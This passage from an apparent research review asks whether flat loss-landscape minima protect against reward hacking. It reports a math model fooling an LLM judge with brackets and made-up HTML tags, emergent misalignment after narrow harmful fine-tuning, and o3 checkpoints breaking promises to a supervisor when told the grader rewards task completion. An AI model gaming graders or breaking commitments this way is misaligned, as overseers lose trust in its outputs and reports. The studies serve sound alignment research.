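Ackermann and colleagues estimated sharpness in one experiment, in which they trained Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model served as the true reward. It labelled the comparisons used to train the proxy reward model and graded the final summaries, so the researchers could check the proxy's accuracy at any point.

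At each checkpoint they shifted the weights by 32 random perturbations ε₁, …, ε₃₂ and took the largest drop in the average proxy reward R:

S = max over i of [R(w) − R(w + εᵢ)]

Like other measurements along random directions, S mostly reflects the average curvature and is weak evidence about volume.

The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which lowers a model's reward as its response probabilities move away from those of the original model. The researchers used a variant called reference resets, in which the current model becomes the new reference every 200 steps and the penalty returns to zero. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, S and the Bradley–Terry loss all fell. The proxy was therefore most accurate when the weights were in flatter regions. However, all three quantities fell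 with time after each reset, so this correlation doesn't show that flatness made the proxy more accurate.

The table gives the share of summaries that the larger reward model preferred to reference summaries.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary KL penalty | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
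| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets gave no gain for the last model, which already did best with the ordinary penalty.

A simpler explanation would be that resets just weaken the KL penalty. In theory, the best policy under a penalty of strength β gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(R/β), where R is now the proxy reward for that response. After k rounds with resets, the factor is e^(kR/β), the same as after one round with strength β/k, so five rounds at β = 0.3 should end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.06.

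After 1,200 steps, the runs with and without resets had reached similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. This comes close to the comparison needed to support the protection argument, since the two models scored about equally on the same proxy but one did better at what the designers wanted. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatter regions, although they show S only for a run with resets.

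The same formula shows how a rare exploit can become common. With β = 0.05, an extra 0.5 of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. An exploit that appears once in 10,000 of the original model's responses would then make up 69% of the trained model's responses. This result depends on how often the original model produces the exploit and how much more reward the exploit earns, but not on the shape of the loss landscape.

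### A judge that models can fool

The clearest reward hacking occurred on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The judge, a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, received each problem, the correct solution, and the trained model's reasoning and answer, then gave a score from 1 to 5. For comparison, the researchers trained other models using a simple answer-checking program instead of the judge. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

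| Training | 0.5B model, judge | 1.5B model, judge | 0.5B model, program | 1.5B model, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The 0.5B results are averages of three runs, while the 1.5B results come from single runs. Without regularization, the judge's scores for the 0.5B model climbed sharply, but its true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had begun to fill its answers with brackets and made-up HTML tags that made the judge misgrade them. The 1.5B model ended up far worse at math than before training.

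In the 0.5B model, the gradient norm rose as the hacking began. Ackermann and colleagues see this as support for their claim that hacks are sharp, but they did not estimate sharpness in these runs.

Ordinary training found the hack because it earned more reward, and flatness made a difference only after the researchers changed the update to favor it. The experiment therefore gives some indirect support to the idea that exploits are sharp. But if the hack was a sharp maximum, the experiment also counts against the idea that sharpness keeps ordinary training away from exploits.

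Even when a program checked the answers, the GSM8K reward offered up to 3 points for formatting and only 2 for correctness. With gradient regularization, the 0.5B model followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems. Ackermann and colleagues consider too much focus on formatting a kind of reward hacking. They also apply the term to a result on MATH, a harder set of problems. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy in the categories the model had originally found hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without regularization but rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. Calling the MATH result reward hacking stretches the term, since a model that gets better at easy problems is still doing what its designers asked.

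The gains were smaller on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano compared the models' responses with reference responses. Gradient regularization raised the win rate from 16.9% with a KL penalty to 18.5% for a 0.5B model, from 27.6% to 29.2% for a 1.5B model, and from 52.8% to 59.2% for a 3B model. The researchers repeated the whole process for the 1.5B model with two more reward models. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty both times, but with the most accurate reward model, reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularization (42.4% against 40.2%). We would expect this if gradient regularization mainly compensates for flaws in the reward model.

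### Whether flatness explains the benefit

Gradient regularization may work for reasons other than flatness. Computing g₂ exactly requires generating new responses from the model with shifted weights, but Ackermann and colleagues save time by reusing the responses from before the shift. They compared both versions, and a third that statistically corrects for the reuse, on summarization with Pythia 1B. The best win rates across four penalty strengths were 58.4% with reused responses, 54.6% with the correction and 53.0% with new responses.

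If the benefit came from flattening the true expected proxy reward, the more exact versions should do at least as well. Ackermann and colleagues explain that new responses make the gradient estimate noisier, and each figure comes from a single run. But even 58.4% is below the 62.2% that the ordinary KL penalty reached with the same model in the main summarization experiment. SAM's robustness to wrong labels depended largely on how it changed the course of training, so a similar explanation is possible here.

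There is related evidence from image generators. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that replaces the reward r(x) for an image x with approximately the lowest reward among similar images,

r(x − ρ∇r/‖∇r‖)

where ρ sets how far the image may change. A high score then counts only if slightly altered images also score well. Combining this with a similar treatment of the weights was the most effective way to reduce reward hacking. Flattening the reward's response to the image itself addresses the second and third steps of the argument more directly than a penalty on the gradient does.

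### Flat but incorrect maxima

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favor flat but incorrect maxima. It might then cause reward hacking, and the gradient norm would be a misleading warning sign. They did not see this happen and know of no proxy reward with such maxima.

The gradient norm could mislead for another reason. Their training method compares the reward for each response with the average for eight responses to the same prompt. If a model uses the same exploit every time and all eight responses get full reward, every difference is zero, and so is the gradient. The exploit would then look perfectly flat. A rising gradient norm could reveal a model that is still moving toward an exploit, but not one that already uses it every time.

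A commenter in *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, a forum discussion of a training method that perturbs the weights directly, doubted that reward hacks are generally more brittle than other strategies. The commenter argued that reward hacking is a category that matters to designers, but nothing in the model or the reward function distinguishes hacks from other strategies, so there is no reason to expect all hacks to be equally sensitive to changes in the weights.

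Small changes to a model's weights may well break the tag trick on GSM8K, because it depends on particular strings that happen to make one judge err. But if a reward model slightly overvalues agreement with the user, a language model can exploit this in many wordings and on almost any topic, so small changes to its weights might hardly reduce the reward. Such an exploit would resemble the solutions that relied on simple image cues and lay in flat regions.

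### Broad misalignment as the more stable solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a similar problem in models trained on fixed examples instead of a reward. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2025), they fine-tuned language models on harmful advice in a single field, such as medicine. The models also began to give harmful or malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A model that gave bad advice only about medicine would also have fit the training data.

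Ordinary fine-tuning led to the general solution, in which the model misbehaves across many fields. To get the narrow one, the researchers added a KL penalty that kept the model's answers in other fields close to those of the original model. They then compared the two solutions on the harmful advice that both had learned from, so the comparison was within one loss landscape. The general solution had a lower loss and a smaller norm, meaning a smaller change to the original model. It was also more stable, as its loss rose more slowly than the narrow one's when the researchers perturbed both solutions.

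If the designers wanted a model that gave bad advice in only one field, perhaps for an experiment, the unintended solution was the flatter one, which is the opposite of what the protection argument assumes. The result fits the idea that flatter solutions generalize more widely, but here the behavior that generalized was harmful.

Like a poisoned network, the narrow solution needs an extra term in the loss. The narrow model also has to encode the condition that it is harmful only when the question is about medicine. On the description-length account, this conditional harmfulness should take more bits than general harmfulness, particularly if the original model already represents harmfulness as a single trait that fine-tuning can strengthen. Consistent with this, Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution influenced the model's predictions more on text like that used in pretraining.

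However, the general solution's lower loss would be enough to explain why training led to it. Its smaller norm may also have made it quicker to reach, since training started from the original model. The experiment shows that training led to the more stable solution, but not that stability was the reason.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach different minima in one narrow fine-tuning task by varying the learning schedule, without adding a penalty. They found no strong cases in which a model stayed better aligned in general while reaching a similar or lower training loss. They could also use the original model's internal activity on a set of questions to partly predict which ones a fine-tuned model would answer badly. This suggests that the form of the misalignment depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

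Other experiments are a reason for caution about how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately and make it hard to bring back. Much of this came from a difference in response length between the two datasets. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. These experiments test stability under further training, and a solution may have that without being stable under random changes to the weights, or the reverse.

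### Seeking reward as a general strategy

A similar choice between one general strategy and many narrow ones may arise when a model trains on many tasks with different graders. The model could learn the intended behavior for each task, or it could learn to work out what each grader rewards, which is known as reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking with the example of a model that could rig the tests for its own code. If the model refrains only because it expects a grader to notice, it is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

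A model that always predicts its graders correctly can behave exactly like one that shares its designers' aims. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents that made opposite claims about what its grader rewarded, then compared how the copies behaved (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

In one test, two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The later version broke its promise 87% of the time when documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its rewards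 increased the average shift in its behavior in response to claims about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried and failed to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to become more common as training continues, because tracking the grader works in many environments. *Physics of RL* supports this with a toy model in which reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it is very rare at first, as long as the tasks are varied enough. This happens because every task reinforces reward-seeking, while more specific habits are reinforced only in some. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, gives a formal, quantitative account of the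 pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers checked this account on different training pipelines and models.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, reach a related result using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's basic form, a trait spreads if individuals that have it tend to reproduce more. Similarly, reinforcement learning can make a trait more common in a language model's responses if responses that show it tend to earn more reward, even if the reward doesn't target the trait.

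None of this work measures sharpness. It explains the spread of reward-seeking by how often the strategy earns reward, without considering the loss landscape. But unlike the hack on GSM8K, reward-seeking can earn exactly the same reward as the intended behavior, so how much of parameter space produces each behavior could in principle affect which one training finds. The description-length account gives some reason to expect a large region for reward-seeking, because a model can reuse one strategy on every task. By the reasoning of Merullo and colleagues, the loss might still be steep in the few directions this strategy depends on, since moving the weights along them would affect every task.

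## Surveys of sharpness across many trained networks

Most of the experiments so far compared a few networks that researchers had deliberately made different. Surveys test how often flatter networks generalize better when the networks come from ordinary training. Researchers train hundreds or thousands of networks with different settings, measure each one's sharpness, and check whether the sharper ones have larger gaps between training and test performance.

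The usual summary is Kendall's rank correlation τ. For every pair of networks, the researchers check whether the sharper one also has the larger gap:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means that the sharper network in a pair always has the larger gap, and a τ of −1 means that it never does. A τ of 0.4 means that the sharper network has the larger gap in 70% of pairs.

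### Correlation across and within groups

A single τ can mislead if some training setting affects both sharpness and the gap. The learning rate, which is the step size η, is an obvious suspect, because it limits the largest eigenvalue to 2/η and also affects generalization. Here is an invented example with six networks and two possible sets of gaps:

| Learning rate | Sharpness | Gap, case A | Gap, case B |
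|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 12 | 4% | 13% |
| 0.03 | 30 | 9% | 8% |
| 0.03 | 34 | 8% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 90 | 13% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 12% | 5% |

In case A, the 12 pairs with different learning rates all agree, and the 3 pairs that share a learning rate all disagree. That gives τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6, even though the sharper network is better at every fixed learning rate. Case B is the reverse, with an overall τ of −0.6 even though the flatter network is better at every fixed learning rate.

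The protection argument is about which solution a given training procedure reaches, so correlations within groups are more relevant to it than correlations across groups.

### The first large surveys

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested over 40 measures that might predict the gap between training and test performance. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including learning rate, batch size and depth, and trained the resulting 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10 until the training loss reached about 0.01. Repeat runs and a second dataset, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

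To deal with the problem of groups, they also computed τ among networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results into a score called Ψ. They calculated that a measure based only on depth, which ranked networks of equal depth at random, would reach an overall τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

Their sharpness measures depend on how far the weights can shift before the network gets 10% of its training examples wrong. Some of the results were:

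| Measure | Overall τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case shift, relative to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case shift, combined with the size of the weights | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Random shift, relative to each weight | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Random shift, combined with the size of the weights | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Size of the weights alone | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| The true gap plus a random error of about 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

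Sharpness did best of all the families of measures. Within groups, the top measure ranked networks slightly better than a noisy reading of the true gap did. Its τ was 0.82 when the networks differed only in depth and 0.76 when they differed only in learning rate, but 0.15 when they differed only in dropout, which switches off random units during training.

Ψ doesn't fully remove the problem, because the one setting that varies within a group can still affect both sharpness and the gap. So Jiang and colleagues also tested how well sharpness predicts the gap when up to two settings are already known. In the least favorable case, knowing which of two networks was sharper by their best sharpness measure removed only about 5% of the remaining uncertainty about which had the larger gap. A comparison measure, made by adding a random error of 5 points to the true gap, did about as well.

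Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued against judging measures by their average performance, because a theory of generalization should hold everywhere in its intended range and an average can hide complete failures. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks, changing one setting per comparison, and discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalization was within the noise. Every measure got the direction wrong in every run of at least one comparison.

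Measures based on flatness were still among the better ones on average. One of them worked well when networks went from three layers to four but failed completely from four to five. When only the learning rate changed, measures based on weight size did best. Expecting a measure to work across every such change is strict if it only describes a rough tendency, but fair if engineers might rely on it as protection.

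### Transformers and larger datasets

These surveys used fairly small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, moved to transformers and larger datasets. Their main measure was adaptive sharpness, which allows each weight wᵢ to move by at most a fraction ρ of its own size:

S = max [L(w + δ) − L(w)], over all shifts with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ|

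The rescaling objection does not apply to this measure, because the permitted shifts scale with the weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues also computed a version with normalized outputs, because otherwise a network looks flatter just by becoming more confident. They compared only networks with the same architecture, on the same training examples, so that every comparison was within one loss landscape.

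The table gives τ between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error. A positive value means that flatter networks did better.

| Networks | Tested on | τ, normalized outputs | τ, raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ResNet-18s | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| 200 vision transformers | CIFAR-10 | −0.20 | −0.68 |
| 56 vision transformers | ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| 72 CLIP models | ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
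| 72 CLIP models | ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| 72 CLIP models | ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| 50 BERT models | MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.04 | 0.04 |

CLIP is a network trained on captioned images, and BERT is an early language model. All the CLIP and BERT models except one CLIP model were trained further on the task in question.

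As in case B, sharpness and test error were strongly correlated among ResNets trained with the same image alterations, but pooling the groups made the correlation weak or negative. The CIFAR-10 transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups.

The results also depended on how sharpness was measured. For the ResNets with raw outputs, increasing ρ from 0.001 to 0.008 changed τ from −0.36 to 0.26. For the 56 ImageNet transformers, the average rise in loss under random shifts, with normalized outputs, had a τ of 0.42 to 0.46, which was an exception to the negative results. But the same measure had a τ between −0.11 and −0.25 among transformers first trained on a larger set of images.

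Andriushchenko and colleagues think sharpness mostly tracks the learning rate. Larger steps led to flatter networks in their CIFAR-10 runs, as the 2/η limit would suggest, and also in the CLIP models. When a network starts from random weights, large steps often help it generalize. But CLIP starts with useful features learned from a much larger dataset, and large steps damage them. The flatter CLIP models had therefore lost more of those features, and they did worse on unfamiliar kinds of images.

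The pattern on unfamiliar data has exceptions. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that flatter detectors tended to have lower error on test sets unlike their training data, although the correlation's strength varied between test sets. Many of the flatter detectors were trained with SAM, which may have helped them in ways other than making them flatter.

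Andriushchenko and colleagues also showed that no single measure of sharpness is right for all data. In a simple linear network, one form of average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, while the worst-case form is proportional to the largest absolute value. A network with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) has a smaller sum than one with (½, ½, ½, ½), 1 versus 2, but a larger maximum, 1 versus ½. The first is therefore flatter by the average measure and the second by the worst-case measure. The right kind of solution is flatter by the average measure if only one input matters, and by the worst-case measure if all of them do.

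### Removing more symmetries

One reply to the negative results is that adaptive sharpness still depends on how the weights represent a function. In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) converted networks to a standard form that removes all the symmetries they identified, so that equivalent versions of the same network count as one. They then measured how the number of errors, rather than the loss, changed as they perturbed each network's weights. Counting errors keeps a network from looking flatter just because it is more confident. Across several architectures and datasets, flatter networks generalized better.

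Transformers have further symmetries. Their attention layers use two weight matrices, Q and K, only through the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Q with QA and K with K(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged:

QA · A⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

Adaptive sharpness corrects for multiplying Q by a number and dividing K by it, but not for mixing their columns in this way. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that this is why earlier studies found weak correlations between sharpness and generalization in transformers. They redefined sharpness to ignore movement along such symmetries, and found strong correlations on both image and text tasks.

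These are good reasons to distrust a weak correlation in a transformer, but they don't explain the ResNet results, where the correlation was strong within groups and disappeared between them.

*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that, on ResNets and a vision transformer, its measure correlates more strongly with the generalization gap than competing measures do. But the measure has an adjustable parameter, and the paper reports results for whichever value gave the highest correlation. This gives it an advantage over measures with nothing to adjust.

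### Larger shifts and a second factor

Another reply draws on Neyshabur and colleagues' earlier argument that sharpness is informative only when considered alongside the size of the weights. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested this without choosing a formula to combine the two. They looked only at pairs in which one network was both flatter and less complex than the other, and counted how often that network had the larger generalization gap. If the measures were uninformative, this would happen about half the time.

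The scale of the shifts mattered most. The choice between the Hessian's trace and its largest eigenvalue made much less difference. For a ResNet18 without batch normalization, with the size of the weights as the measure of complexity, curvature right at the minimum gave the wrong order in 49.5% of such pairs. When Cheng and colleagues instead shifted each weight by random noise with a standard deviation of half the weight's size, the figure fell to 3.4%. The improvement with larger shifts is encouraging for studies of basin volume, which also depends on the loss some distance from the minimum.

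The best measure of complexity was the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Even when Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, this measure combined with the larger shifts put only 2.1% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 29.9% for the size of the weights. One architecture, a WideResNet without batch normalization, remained unexplained, with about 31% of pairs in the wrong order.

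Part of this success may come from defining the gap as test loss minus training loss. Doubling a network's outputs doesn't change its answers but roughly doubles the loss on test examples that the network gets confidently wrong. A measure of output size would therefore predict a gap in loss even among networks with identical accuracy.

### Sharper networks that generalize better

In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained networks from the same ten sets of starting weights, with and without standard methods for improving generalization. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The sharpness values are relative flatness, the measure used in the grokking experiments. Lower values mean flatter minima. Training accuracy can be calculated from the test accuracy and the gap.

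| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 72.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 75 |
| Altered images | 99.0% | 88.6% | 2,903 |
| Altered images and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The flattest networks performed worst, and the best-performing ones were more than a hundred times sharper. A second measure gave the same order and, like relative flatness, doesn't change when layers are rescaled. Even sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is designed to find flat minima, usually led to sharper ones.

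Differences in confidence may explain some of this. Relative flatness falls steeply as a network grows more confident, and the networks trained on altered images fitted the original images less well, so they were probably less confident about them. The comparison between plain training and SAM is cleaner because both reached 100% training accuracy, but SAM may also lower confidence by keeping outputs small, as it seems to do when some labels are wrong.

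Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the pattern to the functions the networks learned. In a toy task with two rings of points, networks became sharper as the rings were moved closer together, even though every network still classified all the test points correctly. This is consistent with what Huang and colleagues inferred from their own ring task. Networks that memorized random labels in the same two-ring task were sharper still, by orders of magnitude on relative flatness. A sharp minimum may therefore come from memorizing or from learning a precise rule.

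They again found that the relationship differed between groups of networks. Flatter networks had smaller generalization gaps among those trained plainly, but not among those trained with altered images and SAM. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) reports a clear link between flatness and a small gap for two architectures. However, its VGG-16 networks clustered by optimizer, and those trained with AdamW were often much sharper than those trained with SGD.

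Fewer surveys cover language models. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) covers GPT-2 models with 124 million weights, trained from scratch on Wikipedia text with different learning rates, batch sizes and levels of weight decay. Ordinary sharpness did not reliably predict the gap in loss, and under AdamW, a common optimizer for language models, the correlation was strongly negative. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that techniques that aid generalization could make language models both better and sharper. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely examined the link between sharpness and generalization for LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune large models by training small added matrices.

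### Shortcuts and the generalization gap

Nearly all the networks in these surveys learned the intended task. The 56 ImageNet transformers, for example, had error rates between 21.8% and 37.2% across a thousand classes. Jiang and colleagues left out networks trained on random labels because an artificially produced set of networks can give a misleading correlation. Their survey is therefore more representative of ordinary training, but it excludes the memorizing solutions that the protection argument is about. A measure can also separate memorizing networks from good ones while ranking the good ones poorly, as Loftus's tail index did.

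Predicting the generalization gap doesn't help identify networks that rely on shortcuts. A network that detects grass instead of cows does equally well on training photographs and on new ones from the same source, so its gap is small and it counts as a success. Its error shows up only on data where grass no longer predicts cows.

The BERT models allow a test of this kind. Their task, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and one shortcut is to say yes whenever the two share most of their words. A separate test set, HANS, contains pairs on which this shortcut fails, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The 50 models differed only in their random seeds and did almost equally well on MNLI, but their accuracy on one group of HANS pairs ranged from 5% to 55%, which shows that they relied on the shortcut to different degrees.

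On that group of pairs, all 12 versions of sharpness that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried correlated negatively with error, from −0.09 to −0.24 for worst-case shifts and from −0.16 to −0.58 for random ones. So the models that relied less on word overlap tended to be sharper, although the link was often weak. On another group of HANS pairs, the correlation for random shifts was slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.24. Even the best model got 45% of the first group of pairs wrong, so the comparison is between models that relied more or less heavily on the shortcut, and none had learned to ignore it.

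## Whether smaller volume keeps training away from a solution

A loophole's small volume matters only if training tends to avoid small regions. The second premise of the protection argument is that training ends in a low-loss region with a probability roughly proportional to the region's volume. Most of the experiments so far compared solutions with each other and did not test this premise.

### Drawing weights at random

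The cleanest test replaces training with random guessing. A researcher draws all of a network's weights at random, discards the network if it misclassifies any training example, and repeats until one classifies them all correctly. This procedure, called guess and check, satisfies the second premise exactly, because its chance of ending in any part of the fitting region equals that part's share of the region's volume. If SGD also satisfies the premise, the two methods should produce networks that are about equally accurate on new examples.

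Guess and check is also a form of Bayesian inference. The random weights define a prior over functions, and discarding the networks that don't fit the training data updates that prior. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021) that SGD behaves much like such a sampler, so the preference for good solutions comes mainly from the network's architecture. Peleg and Hein object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) that the approximation behind this claim requires infinitely wide networks.

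Testing the claim directly on ordinary networks takes a lot of compute. A random function fits 32 yes-or-no labels only once in 4.3 billion tries, and each further label doubles that number. Direct tests have therefore used very small training sets.

### A match that depended on the starting weights

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2022), Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran guess and check on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2 to 32 training images. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Their network had over 10,000 weights and could fit the training images while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the randomly drawn networks did about as well as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear models. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this.

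The match held only between networks with similar training loss, after each layer's weights were rescaled to a standard size. In slides for a talk on the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do much better, because guess and check mostly finds networks with higher loss. They also tried gradient-free search methods on larger training sets and again found accuracy similar to SGD's, but note that this result doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis.

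Peleg and Hein attributed the match between SGD and guess-and-check to the starting weights. They used each method to fit 2,000 networks to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, SGD scored 83.6% on new images and guess-and-check scored 82.8%. With a standard initialization, which scales the starting weights to each layer's size, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess-and-check's stayed about the same.

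Large starting weights hurt SGD because they make the network's outputs large. Once such a network classifies every training image correctly, its loss and gradient are tiny. With logistic loss, the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the output's margin in favor of the correct label. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 but 0.000000002 at m = 20, so SGD practically stops. Guess and check isn't affected, because multiplying a layer of these rectified networks by a positive number doesn't change which class has the highest output.

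Peleg and Hein also compared the random networks with SGD networks after a single pass through the data, when the two had comparable losses. At the same loss, the SGD networks were still more accurate.

The choice of rescaling also led to a disagreement about width. Chiang and colleagues had found that random networks of similar loss generalize better as the network gets wider, and took this as a sign that good solutions gain volume. They divided each output by the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A layer that passes 100 signals through unchanged has a norm of 10, although it doesn't amplify anything. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input, so the result estimates how far an image is from the decision boundary. When loss was measured this way, wider random networks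 were less accurate than narrower ones with the same loss. When networks weren't grouped by loss, width made little difference to guess and check but clearly improved SGD.

As a last check, they started SGD from networks that guess and check had already found. SGD improved nearly all of them, and they ended up about as good as networks trained in the usual way. (Liu and colleagues had seen plain SGD stay close to a bad minimum, but their starting weights came from training on random labels.)

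Peleg and Hein conclude that functions that generalize as well as those SGD finds occupy only a small part of the parameter volume that fits the training data. The second premise, that training finds solutions in proportion to their volume, was therefore false in these experiments, and SGD generalized better than the premise predicts. Peleg and Hein attribute this advantage to SGD's preference for wide margins between the data and the decision boundary. That preference would not necessarily help against shortcut cues, which may separate the training examples more widely than the intended rule does.

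### Larger training sets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They used simulation methods from molecular physics, which Zhang, Shang and colleagues later applied to grokking, to estimate how much volume each combination of training loss and test performance occupies on four tasks. At low training loss, the test performance that occupied the most volume generally matched or exceeded what SGD reached. This advantage over SGD was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

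Yang and colleagues used larger training sets than Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 images. They also compared networks at low training loss, whereas guess and check accepts any network that classifies the training data correctly, even by a small margin.

A follow-up on modular arithmetic suggests that ordinary training can miss the high-volume solutions and end in an untypical part of the fitting region, even when its test accuracy is just as good. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) took networks that generalized perfectly and trained them to memorize new, noisy data. Networks sampled from the high-volume region kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those originally trained with AdamW dropped to about 75%. The high-volume networks also had weights of higher effective rank, both before and after memorizing the noisy data.

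### Counting binary networks

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. To test training sets between the two extremes, they used binary networks, in which each weight is either +1 or −1, so volume is the number of networks. Their base network has 75,958 weights, which gives 2^75,958 possible networks, far too many to check. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Density of states in neural networks* that checking every setting of even 100 binary weights, at one per nanosecond, would take more than 10¹³ years.

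Like Mele and colleagues, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which estimates such numbers without counting. Let g(A, Q) be the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), and start from some setting of the weights.
2. Propose flipping the signs of a few weights (three to nine in these experiments), and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
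3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, keep the old weights.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at e ≈ 2.718, and add one to that pair's count of visits.
5. Repeat until all pairs have had a similar number of visits, for example when the least visited has at least 80% of the average. Then reset the counts and replace f by its square root.
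6. Stop when the logarithm of f is at most 2⁻¹⁷.

Step 4 makes the walk less and less likely to return to places it has visited often. Suppose there are a million networks with 50% test accuracy for every one with 75%. A plain random walk would almost never reach a 75% network. Once the estimates are right, a proposed move from a 50% network to a 75% network always succeeds, and a move back succeeds once in a million tries, so the walk spends equal time at both accuracies. Equal visits therefore suggest that g has the right proportions.

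Pakman and colleagues ran several walks in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. Each step requires testing a network on the whole test set, and the longest run took 645 hours. The table compares the most common test accuracy among perfectly fitting networks, which is roughly what guess and check would reach, with the accuracy after gradient descent (GD).

| Dataset and network | 30 images: random | 30 images: GD | 300 images: random | 300 images: GD | 600 images: random | 600 images: GD |
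|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% | 58.7% | 66.6% | 83.2% | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% | 55.2% | 70.5% | 78.8% | 72.9% | 85.5% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% | 59.5% | 68.7% | 84.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% |
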